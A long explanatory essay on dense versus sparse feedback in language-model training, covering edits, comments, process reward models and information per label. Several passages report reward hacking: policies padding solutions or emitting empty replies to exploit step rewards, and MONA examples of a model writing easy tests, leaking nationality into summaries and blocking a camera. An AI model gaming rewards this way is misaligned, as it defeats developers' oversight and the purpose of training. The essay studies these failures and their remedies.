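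The 36 extra seconds also seem too short for annotators to have highlighted about 10 spans and ticked about 40 reasons. More likely, marking replaced some of the thinking that a comparison requires anyway, since annotators had to read a source document and two long responses in either case. With short responses, the two tasks would share less reading, so marking would probably increase the time by a larger fraction.

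### How much of the improvement came from the people?

The baseline had two disadvantages. It learned from pairs of ordinary samples, whereas the other preference-trained models learned from responses that Llama had deliberately improved. It also started from the original Llama, while the other models started from the version that had already been trained to imitate the final rewrites. The second difference may not matter much, because imitation alone barely changed the score (1377 against 1383), though it could still have made the later training work better.

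The first difference matters more because language models can often improve their own answers when asked, so some of the gain might have appeared without any human marks. CH-Wang and colleagues could have tested this by asking Llama to revise its responses with no marks, or with marks in random places, but they didn't. They list marks from a language model as something still to try. Their results show that marks and rewrites together beat comparisons, but not how much the marks contributed.

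The annotators also disagreed on what to mark. On 100 responses that all four judged, agreement on the preferred response was moderate, at a kappa of 0.47, and agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators left out problems they would have accepted if someone else had pointed them out. This is plausible, and could be tested by showing annotators each other's marks. If it is wrong, the model is learning four people's separate tastes from 277 responses, and feedback from another four people might change it in a different way.

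### One edit, three kinds of training

An edit gives more information than a mark because it includes the correction. It can also take no extra work, since people who use a model for writing or coding fix its drafts anyway. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that a single edit supports three kinds of training. If a user changes 1899 to 1889 in the Eiffel Tower answer, the model can learn to imitate the corrected text or, through DPO, to prefer it to the original. The amount of editing, here 1 token in 120, can also serve as a penalty in reinforcement learning.

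Whether to train a model to imitate edited text or to prefer it over the draft depends on how thoroughly people edit. Imitation works well if the edited text is close to what the user wanted. But a user in a hurry may fix only the worst problem, and imitation then teaches the model to reproduce the problems that remain. Preference training requires only that the edited text is better than the draft.

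Misra and colleagues tested the first two kinds of training with simulated users. Qwen 3 32B simulated a user with hidden preferences about summaries and emails, and edited drafts by Llama 3.1 8B. One version of this user, the thorough user, applied all its preferences to each draft, while the partial user applied only some. After training, every model wrote for the thorough user. The figures below give the amount of editing as a fraction of the draft's length, so lower is better.

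| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation improved summaries a lot when the edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial, as the theory predicts. DPO was less predictable. It produced worse summaries than no training did when the edits were thorough, perhaps because the DPO models tended to repeat themselves, but it was the best or joint best method for emails.

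Misra and colleagues recommend the last method because its worst result was closest to the best available. This method tries out the trained models on live users and favours whichever model's responses need the least editing. It scored 0.159, against 0.161 for combining the two losses, but this difference is far smaller than the variation between runs, so the two are effectively tied. Real people may edit less consistently than a language model working from a list of preferences.

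### From edits to token rewards

Comparing a draft with its edited version shows which tokens changed, and Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, used this to train a reward model that scores every token. They define the reward of a response as the average of its token rewards:

$$R(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

The reward model learns from the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with the edited response $y'$ as the winner. If both versions have the same length, and the tokens they share earn the same reward in each, then those tokens cancel and only the changed ones count:

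$$R(y') - R(y) = \frac{1}{T}\Big(\sum_{t \in \text{changed}} r'_t - \sum_{t \in \text{changed}} r_t\Big)$$

For the Eiffel Tower answer, the right-hand side is the reward for "1889" minus the reward for "1899", divided by 120. Only the token that changed gets credit or blame. But the two tokens' rewards would have to differ by 120 for the corrected answer to score one point higher, which corresponds to a 73% probability of being preferred. Averaging therefore weakens the signal from a small correction in a long response.

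Both assumptions can also fail. Tokens after the edit follow different text, so their rewards can change. If the edit makes the response longer, the rewards of the shared tokens no longer cancel, and the reward model can reduce its loss by lowering those rewards for no good reason.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, Claude-2, a language model from Anthropic, made the edits, although the abstract attributes them to annotators. They trained LLaMA-7B on these edits, and a Claude model judged the results against answers from DaVinci-003. Their full method won 51.6% of the time, compared with 46.5% for standard RLHF, a figure they took from an earlier paper. Using the edits with an ordinary whole-response reward gave 51.2%. Each figure has a margin of 1.8 points, so the token rewards made no measurable difference to quality, but they let PPO reach its best result in 2 hours instead of 4.

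So nearly all of the gain came from the edited data. Claude-2 was a much stronger model than the LLaMA-7B it was correcting, and some of its knowledge and style presumably went into the edits. A judge from the same model family may also have been biased toward the results. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about human editors. CH-Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by having Llama rewrite its own responses.

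### People edit in things the model couldn't know

Another problem with edits made during real work is that the editor often knows more than the model did. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, looked at 30,000 patient visits for which an AI product had drafted the doctor's notes from a recording. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one addition or change that the model's input didn't support. For example, a doctor might add a test result that nobody mentioned during the visit. This improves the note, but a model trained to imitate it learns to write down test results it has never seen.

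Real edited notes are private, so Jeong and colleagues built a substitute from 5,821 public hospital records. Three small models drafted summaries of each patient's stay, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written. Nurse practitioners checked 25 of these edits and found them all reasonable.

Training on the raw edits brought all three models closer to the clinicians' summaries. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the overlap in medical terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38. But its factual accuracy, scored from 1 to 5 against the patient's earlier notes, fell from 3.39 to 1.94, which a developer who checked only the match with the clinicians' summaries would have missed.

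Jeong and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 identify the unsupported edits and undo them before training. The resulting models kept most of the improvement and lost little or no accuracy. In a small check on 10 patients, nurse practitioners found the original model's summaries better supported than those of the model trained on unfiltered edits in 80% of cases. With filtered edits, the trained model's summaries were at least as well supported as the original's in 90% of cases.

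The filter wasn't especially accurate, but it was apparently accurate enough. For one of the models, it matched clinicians' judgments of whether an edit had support in about 78% of cases. GPT-5.5 both wrote and filtered the edits, so they may have been easier for it to sort than real ones, although the main findings largely held when Claude Opus 4.8 did the filtering. Some edits may also have looked unsupported only because the public records are incomplete.

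A stricter filter also removed edits that seemed to reflect one clinician's habits, such as preferring bullet points. For this filter, GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts were unanimous on 16. Telling errors from personal preferences is hard when people compare responses, and seeing the actual correction doesn't make it much easier.

This is less of a worry in the experiments on marked spans, because the annotators worked from the same documents as the model. Developers who train models on everyday edits can't be sure that the people making the edits did the same.

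### Written comments

A comment is quicker to write than a full correction and can cover things that are awkward to mark, such as a missing argument. But a language model can't train directly on "you left out the main reason". In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) had a model do the correcting. People commented on the most important flaw in a summary of a Reddit post, GPT-3 wrote five revisions in response, and a model picked the one that seemed to follow the comment best. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce the chosen revision from the post alone.

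This works only if the model can follow the comment. When Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest, with 175 billion parameters, did it exactly right 38.5% of the time, while the smaller ones succeeded between 1% and 8% of the time. This is less of a problem now, as the 8-billion-parameter Llama that CH-Wang and colleagues used could carry out a series of separate revisions.

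With up to 5,000 comments, fine-tuning on the revisions worked at least as well as fine-tuning on human-written summaries. Adding comparisons helped further. The fine-tuned model wrote 64 summaries, and a reward model trained on comparisons chose one. People preferred the chosen summary to a human-written one about 50.8% of the time, so it roughly matched good human writing. Comments and comparisons seem to complement each other here, because comments improve the summaries the model writes and comparisons help select the best one.

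In the selection step, the revision the model picked beat a random one 56% of the time, but the longest revision did so 65% of the time. Evaluators preferred longer summaries, so some of the benefit credited to comments might come from the revisions' length.

Collecting the data and running the human evaluations cost $40,000. The price of a comment alone can't be calculated from this total, because the same worker also compared two summaries and wrote an ideal one for each post. Together, the three tasks cost at most $8 per training post.

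### Learning from what users say next

People who chat with a model often comment on its answers without being paid to. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses these comments without asking anyone to label or rewrite anything. In its example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, and the model answers "YES, water is wet." The user complains that she wanted only yes or no. The method then adds her complaint to the prompt and uses the model to calculate how probable each token of the original answer would have been with that prompt.

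Each token gets a positive score if seeing the complaint makes it more probable, and a negative score if it makes it less probable. "YES" gets a positive score and the rest of the sentence a negative one, so a complaint about the whole answer becomes a score for every token. Training then moves the model towards what it would have written if it had seen the complaint. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, also train a model to learn from comments that it won't see in use. Both methods are forms of self-distillation.

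Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on about 14,000 real conversations containing some 50,000 user replies. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 and Qwen3-4B from 37.9 to 46.1. Qwen3-4B also got worse at hard mathematics and coding prompts, falling from 9.0 to 7.8. Two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, improved by about a point each. These gains are modest, but the users were complaining about mistakes made by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which wrote the original answers. Training a model on complaints about its own mistakes might well improve it more.

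The scores depend on how well the model interprets the user's reply. If a user wrongly insists that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, a model that accepts this claim will lower the score of the correct date. The method also learns nothing from conversations that end after one answer, whether the user left satisfied or gave up. These made up about 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations in the original set.

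## Is it better to check every reasoning step or only the answer?

In mathematics, outcome supervision gives sparse feedback by checking only the final answer against an answer key, which costs almost nothing. Process supervision gives dense feedback by marking every step, which requires a person or model that can follow the argument. Marking steps is clearly better for finding errors in reasoning, and it sometimes helps pick the best of many solutions. In reinforcement learning, however, models have learned to exploit step scores, and checking answers has been more dependable.

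### Scoring the steps and combining the scores

A process reward model reads a solution and, at the end of each step, outputs the probability $p_i$ that the step is correct. It learns from solutions in which each of the $K$ steps has a label $y_i$, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

Scoring a step 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss if the step is correct and about 2.3 if it is incorrect.

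Steps after the first mistake are hard to label. If a solution finds that x is 2 when it is 3, the algebra that follows can be valid and still lead to a wrong answer. Researchers therefore stop labelling at the first error or count every later step as incorrect.

To compare whole solutions, the step scores have to become one number. Here are three made-up solutions and three ways of combining their scores.

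| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps at 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 3.6 |
| Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| Five steps at 0.9 and one at 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 4.7 |

If the steps are independent, the product of their scores estimates the chance that every step is correct. It penalizes long solutions, so the ten-step solution ranks below the four-step one even though each of its steps is more likely to be correct. With the minimum, a solution's score is that of its weakest step, regardless of length. The sum is a poor way to choose a solution because it ranks one with a probable error above a shorter one without, but reinforcement learning adds up rewards by default.

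### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two methods. It used a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model and grade-school math problems from GSM8K, and measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a faulty step.

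| Training and selection | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human-written solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, outcome reward model picks | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, process reward model picks | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two methods produced nearly the same share of correct answers, but the model trained only on answers more often reached them through faulty reasoning. In one solution, it calculated that a man uses six face masks a day, then doubled this because "there are 2 days in a day". The answer, 12 masks every two days, was correct.

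The size of this gap is uncertain because it comes from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The error rates are 7.9% and 4.8% when counting only errors that both raters found, and 31.7% and 18.0% when counting errors that either found. The second model also imitated complete solutions of hundreds of tokens each, whereas a final answer takes one to four tokens, so this isn't a comparison of step labels with answer labels.

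The two reward models allow a more direct comparison, and they differ by less than a point. But the process reward model started from the outcome model's parameters and then trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions, so it had little opportunity to outperform that model. The outcome model had also learned to judge steps to some extent without step labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a reward model than working out the final answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

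### 800,000 step labels

About six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and far more labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They fine-tuned GPT-4 to write solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, and paid people to mark each step as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

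In the main test, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and a reward model picked one solution per problem. The process reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems when it ranked solutions by the product of their step scores, and for 77.6% when it ranked them by the minimum. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model got 72.9% right, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

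The two reward models had learned from different data, though. The outcome model had about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random, while the process model had solutions that the team had chosen for being informative. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with much smaller models. Human labels would have cost too much, so their large process reward model stood in for the labellers. They trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions with three kinds of label:

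- a check of the final answer
- the large model's verdict on the whole solution, which passed only if every step did
- the large model's verdict on each step, up to the first error

Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data, and the large model's whole-solution verdicts beat the answer check. The whole-solution verdicts did better than the answer check because they are more accurate, since the large model can reject a right answer that came from wrong reasoning. That gap is therefore not an effect of density. The gap between step labels and whole-solution verdicts does isolate density, because the same model judged the same solutions and the only difference was whether it judged each step or the whole solution.

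This is good evidence that a reward model learns more from each solution when the labels are dense. Whether it also learns more per dollar depends on whether there is an answer key. With a key, outcome labels are free. Without one, Lightman and colleagues point out, a person has to look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is right, so marking it adds little to the cost.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" also tried to get more value from each label. People were given solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the model had to be mistaken about at least one step. In the simulation with small models, this form of active learning was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random, an estimate based on the slopes of fitted lines. Retraining the selecting model along the way should have helped, but it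 made the process unstable, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

Lightman and colleagues used the reward model to choose among finished solutions, not to train GPT-4. A model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which can't happen when the reward model only chooses among finished solutions.

### Labelling a step by finishing the solution

Few developers can afford 800,000 human labels. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human labelers with an automatic procedure. A language model, called the completer, takes a solution up to a given step and finishes it several times, and a program checks each final answer. The step's soft label is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer. Its hard label is "correct" if at least one completion does. This procedure produces dense labels, but the answer key is their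 only source of outside information.

Suppose a problem asks for the cost of seeding a square lawn with 4-metre sides at $3 per square metre. The answer is $48. These are four possible first steps, with invented results for eight completions.

| First step | Is it right? | Completions reaching $48 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The area is 4 × 4 = 16" | Yes | 7 | 0.875 | Correct |
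| "The area is 4 × 2 = 8" | No | 0 | 0 | Incorrect |
| "The area is 4 × 4 = 18" | No | 2 | 0.25 | Correct |
| "The area is the length of the edge, 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16" | No | 8 | 1 | Correct |

In the third row, two completions corrected the slip, which is enough for a hard label of "correct". In the last row, the step confuses area with perimeter, but both are 16 for this square, so every completion succeeds. This wrong step scores higher than the right one, which had a single failed completion because of a slip in the final multiplication.

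More completions don't necessarily make hard labels more accurate. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the chance that at least one completion succeeds, and the step is labeled "correct", is 34% with four completions and 57% with eight. Wang, Li and colleagues saw this effect when they checked 160 steps by hand. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions, and accuracy fell as they added more. A correct step can also be labeled "incorrect". If the rest of the problem is so hard that the completer succeeds only 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that all eight completions fail.

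The 86% figure probably overstates the quality of the labels that Wang, Li and colleagues trained on, because it was measured on easy GSM8K problems with a 70-billion-parameter completer. A 7-billion-parameter model labelled the training set instead, using eight completions per step. The procedure also needs a lot of computing, since a six-step solution takes 40 completions (eight for each step except the last, which already contains the answer) and the training set had about 440,000 solutions.

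Wang, Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B using PPO with a reward at the end of each reasoning step, and the step rewards required no human labels. The model's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with an outcome reward model reached 81.8% and 31.3%, about two points lower on each benchmark.

### Each kind of label wins its own test

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba (2024) built *ProcessBench* to test whether these reward models could find errors. People with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first mistake, if there was one, in 3,400 solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share containing an error was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on one set of olympiad problems and 51.8% on a harder set. These figures are for 2024 models, but they show why completion labels are least reliable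 on hard problems, where a completion that reaches the right answer is weak evidence that the steps before it were sound.

The benchmark's score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on solutions without, so a reward model that approves everything scores zero. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used the benchmark to compare three sources of step labels. They also tested how well each reward model picked one of eight solutions, a task on which a majority vote got 66.2%.

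| Source of step labels | Training samples | Right answer, best of eight | Error-finding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The order reverses between the two tests. Completion labels, which measure whether a step leads to the right answer, do best when the test is about right answers, while human labels, which mark the first error, do best at finding that error. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern with ratings and comparisons. The differences in the best-of-eight column are small, however, and none of the three reward models beat the majority vote.

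The reversal also helps explain why Wang, Li and colleagues found that their automatic labels worked better than PRM800K, since they tested how often the reward model picked a solution with the right answer. They also had four times as much data, and their solutions came from models like the ones they tested, whereas GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K.

The weakness of completion labels is clearest on solutions that contain a mistake but still reach the right answer. A reward model trained on the Math-Shepherd data located the mistake in 3.8% of these cases on average, compared with 38.2% for one trained on PRM800K. Zhang and colleagues conclude that many process reward models have shifted toward judging outcomes instead of steps. They also found that multiplying the step scores or taking the minimum works well with human or AI-judge labels, but that using only the last step's score works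 better with completion labels. Each score from a model trained on completion labels already predicts whether the final answer will be right, so multiplying the scores makes little sense.

To fix this, they kept a solution only if the completions and an AI judge agreed on where the first error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, but the rest worked about as well for finding errors as the judge's labels on the full set. Using this filter on a larger dataset, they trained a 72-billion-parameter process reward model that scored 78.3 for finding errors, while an outcome reward model of the same size scored 38.9. But in picking the best of eight solutions, the process model scored 69.3% and the outcome model 68.9%, so a developer who cares only about right answers gains little from a great deal of labelling.

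### Models learn to exploit step scores

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong reasoning model mainly by reinforcement learning with automatic checks of final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists process reward models among the approaches that DeepSeek tried without success, and gives three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is right, since automatic labels are unreliable and human labels don't scale. Third, a policy in training learns to exploit a learned reward model, so the developer has to keep retraining the reward model, which complicates the whole training process.

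Models can exploit step-level rewards partly because the step scores are summed. If a sound step scores 0.9, a wrong step scores −0.9, and repeating part of the question counts as a sound step, a model can cancel the penalty for a wrong step by repeating part of the question once.

| Response | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Five sound steps | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Four sound steps and one wrong step | 2.7 | −0.9 |
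| The same, plus six repetitions of the question | 8.1 | −0.9 |

When step rewards are summed, a padded wrong solution gets almost twice the reward of a correct one. Wu and colleagues' sentence-level rewards had the same weakness, which a penalty for irrelevant text limited.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) saw a different version of this in *Stop Summation*. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen models on mathematics. In one example, the opening steps, which only planned the solution, got high scores, and the later calculations got low ones because they contained mistakes. Summing the rewards made the planning more likely and the calculations less likely, which teaches a model to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30, from 39.5 before training.

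Their fix is to replace the sum with the minimum. If $w$ is the worst step, with the lowest reward, the return for step $t$ becomes

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's reward, and later steps receive nothing, so extra steps can no longer raise the total. Training stayed stable for more than 200 training steps, and the method reached the same accuracy on MATH problems as answer checking in about 30% of the training steps. It was more efficient per generated response but less efficient per human label, since the reward model needed PRM800K and the answer checks needed a key for 8,000 problems.

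Using the minimum step reward can also be exploited, because a response with no mathematics contains no wrong step. Around training step 270, the model began to produce empty replies, or "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday". Such replies appeared in every run that used step rewards alone. Cheng and colleagues blame the design of the reward model, which scores each step from the text so far and so can't account for whether anything follows.

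Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems largely prevented it. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average over the five benchmarks was 49.3 with step rewards, 48.3 with answer checks, and 53.3 with both. Most of the combined method's lead over answer checks alone comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems, where it solved nine more. Without that set, the lead would be less than a point. The combined method also scored highest with the other two Qwen models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points over the next best method, so it probably helps somewhat. But all these scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show any collapse that came later.

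### Attempts to repair step rewards

One reply to DeepSeek's objections is to keep retraining the reward model without collecting step labels. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (PRIME), Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) update the reward model throughout training on the policy's latest solutions, using only the correctness of the final answers. Each token's reward comes from comparing the probabilities that the reward model and a reference model assign to it, much like the log-ratios in DPO. The continual updates make the reward model harder for the policy to exploit. Cui and colleagues report that PRIME reached the same training reward as answer checks alone in about 40% as many training steps.

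These rewards seem to speed up training without judging individual steps well. When Zhang and colleagues tested two reward models from the same project, both scored about 31 at finding errors, while their own model trained on completion labels scored 40.1. On Cheng and colleagues' benchmarks, the PRIME model averaged 48.9 and their own model trained with answer checks averaged 48.3, though the two were trained on different data.

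Another reply is to reward each step by how much it changes the chance of success, as Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) do in *Rewarding Progress*. If four of eight completions succeed before a step and six succeed after it, the reward is 0.25. A step that repeats the question doesn't change the chance, so its reward is zero. The rewards for a whole solution add up to the overall change, however many steps it has, as they did for the sentence rewards in Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment. Setlur and colleagues estimate the chances with a separate model, because the chance would hardly change from step to step for a policy that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. In reinforcement learning, they report five to six times the sample efficiency of an outcome reward model, per generated response. But the method still relies on completions, so the step that confused area with perimeter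 would get full credit.

The most convincing improvement has been to let the reward model reason before it gives a score. When Zheng and colleagues prompted general language models to find the first error, OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9, against 56.5 for a conventional reward model trained on PRM800K. Reasoning models can check a calculation by redoing it, and they can be told to reject an empty reply. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models as step checkers with about 1% of the labels in PRM800K, and these checkers beat conventional reward models trained on the full set. Good step labels are still scarce, and *R-PRM* (2025), which proposes a reasoning reward model, describes the shortage as unsolved.

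Reward models that reason are slower, however. A conventional process reward model scores every step in a single pass over the solution, while a reasoning model may generate pages of text to check it. Reinforcement learning produces huge numbers of solutions, and checking them this way can easily take more compute than generating them.

### Where this stands in 2026

Checking only the answer has become standard for problems with checkable answers. The training sequence Lambert describes for 2026 relies heavily on automatic checks, and separately trained process reward models have no comparable role in it.

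Checking the reasoning matters more where there is no short answer to compare, as with proofs. DeepSeek returned to the problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) because a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. Its grader is a language model that reads a complete proof, writes out the faults it finds and gives the whole proof one score. DeepSeek used this grader as the reward model for training a proof writer. This is sparse feedback by the definition used here, because one score covers the whole proof, even though that score depends on every step. A single score avoids the need to define a step or combine step scores, and the policy gains nothing by adding steps. The drawback, as with answer-only checking, is that the score doesn't identify which part of a failed proof lost marks.

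### Approving steps as a safety measure

Another argument for process supervision doesn't depend on accuracy. A model rewarded for results may learn to get them by means its developers wouldn't accept. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction, which might steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judged each action on its merits, a later change in users' preferences wouldn't affect the reward for the action that caused it, so training wouldn't encourage the manipulation. Lightman and colleagues make a similar argument and add that process supervision improved performance in their experiments, so developers wouldn't have to give up capability for safety.

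This protection comes from judging each step before its results are known and not passing later rewards back to it. Uesato and colleagues did this in their reinforcement learning with a process reward model by treating each step as a separate episode. Dense rewards don't automatically provide the same protection, because ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that come after it, so a step can still earn reward by making a later step look good. Completion labels don't provide it either, since they reward a step for leading to success by any route.

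Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step $t$ to maximise the sum of present and future rewards. MONA trains it to maximise

$$r_t + a_t$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $a_t$ is the approval of an overseer, who judges whether the action looks like a sensible part of a plan. The overseer can think as far ahead as she likes, but the model can't gain from consequences that she didn't foresee.

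"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary training in three settings where a model could cheat over several steps. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and its reward depended on passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests. In the second, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries, with a reward that favoured some nationalities. Ordinary training taught it to include the applicant's nationality in the summary. In the third, a simple grid, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera would stop it once it had done so. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in more boxes. MONA prevented the cheating in all three settings.

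The researchers built these small settings to contain a known multi-step cheat, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how often it would be needed. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as an action that fools the overseer. It also gives up any good strategy that the overseer doesn't recognise as good, and this loss will grow as models become more capable than the people judging them.

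Applying the same approval to a model's private reasoning is riskier. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that graders like while doing something else, and developers would then lose one of their best ways of noticing. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues counted it as an advantage that process supervision "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought". OpenAI, by contrast, keeps automated graders from seeing the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, according to "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training" (September 2026). That policy is compatible with MONA, because the overseer can approve the tests or the loan summary without grading the reasoning that produced them.

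## How many fewer samples should dense feedback need in theory?

In theory, how many fewer samples dense feedback needs depends on what the model is learning and how varied its data are. The amount of information in each label suggests that dense feedback could need far fewer. But a 2025 theorem limits how many more samples sparse feedback needs when the data cover the right situations. That condition is harder to meet with long texts, and the results that show a larger gap are for problems that also differ in other ways.

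### Bits per label

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so a comparison of two responses carries at most 1 bit. An annotator who picks the better response 75% of the time conveys only about 0.19 bits per comparison, because nobody knows which of her choices are wrong. The calculation is the same as for the coin-tossing annotators earlier.

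Here are similar calculations for other judgements of the Eiffel Tower answer, in which one of six sentences is false.

| Judgement | Most information it can carry |
|---|---|
| Comparison with another answer | 1 bit |
| Comparison, right 75% of the time | 0.19 bits |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 2.8 bits |
| Naming the false sentence | 2.6 bits |
| Naming the false sentence, right 75% of the time | 1.2 bits |
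| "True" or "false" for each sentence | 6 bits |

The fifth row assumes wrong guesses are spread evenly across the other five sentences. The last row assumes each sentence is as likely to be false as true. If only one sentence in six is false on average, most of the labels are predictable and the six together carry about 3.9 bits.

A sparse rating can carry slightly more information than naming the false sentence, because information depends on how many verdicts are possible and how predictable they are. The comparison also depends on how long each kind of feedback takes to give. Wu and colleagues' workers could compare four answers in the time it took to mark one. Four answers have 24 possible orders, so a full ranking carries up to 4.6 bits, about as much as the sentence labels for one answer.

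The number of bits needed to identify a reward function sets a minimum number of labels. Finding the right one among a million candidates takes about 20 bits, which requires at least 20 perfect comparisons, or about 106 from the annotator who is right 75% of the time. If the annotators name false sentences instead, the minimum is 8 perfect labels or 17 imperfect ones. These minimums are reachable only if every question splits the remaining candidates as evenly as possible, and ordinary prompts don't do that.

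### Bits per episode

In reinforcement learning, a pass/fail check gives at most 1 bit per episode, however long the response is. It gives less when the result is predictable. If a model passes 1% of the time, a check gives about 0.08 bits on average, because nearly every result is the expected failure.

Dwarkesh Patel's blog post *bits per sample* calculates the information per unit of computation by multiplying the number of samples per unit of computation by the bits in each sample. In reinforcement learning, long responses reduce the number of samples, and he argues that for most of training each sample also carries much less information than in supervised learning. Toby Ord calculates similarly, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, that a pass/fail task that takes more than a million tokens gives the model less than one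 bit per million tokens.

Token scores don't have this fixed limit, because a longer response receives more of them. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, states that reinforcement learning provides a fixed amount of information per episode, $O(1)$ bits, while scores from a teacher model provide $O(N)$ bits, which grow in proportion to the number of tokens $N$. The post credits this argument to *LoRA Without Regret*, also from Thinking Machines.

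Pretraining can provide even more information. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each correct next token can carry up to 17 bits, so a text as long as the Eiffel Tower answer could carry about 2,000 bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from this kind of count and treats it as a puzzle that reinforcement learning still works when, by that count, it should be hopelessly inefficient.

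Part of the explanation is that these figures are upper limits, as Ord cautions. After "The Eiffel", the token "Tower" is almost certain, so a trained model learns almost nothing from it. Many of the remaining bits concern things the developer doesn't care about. For example, a teacher's preference for "opened in 1889" over "first welcomed visitors in 1889" provides information about wording, but not about whether the answer is right, as a check of the date would.

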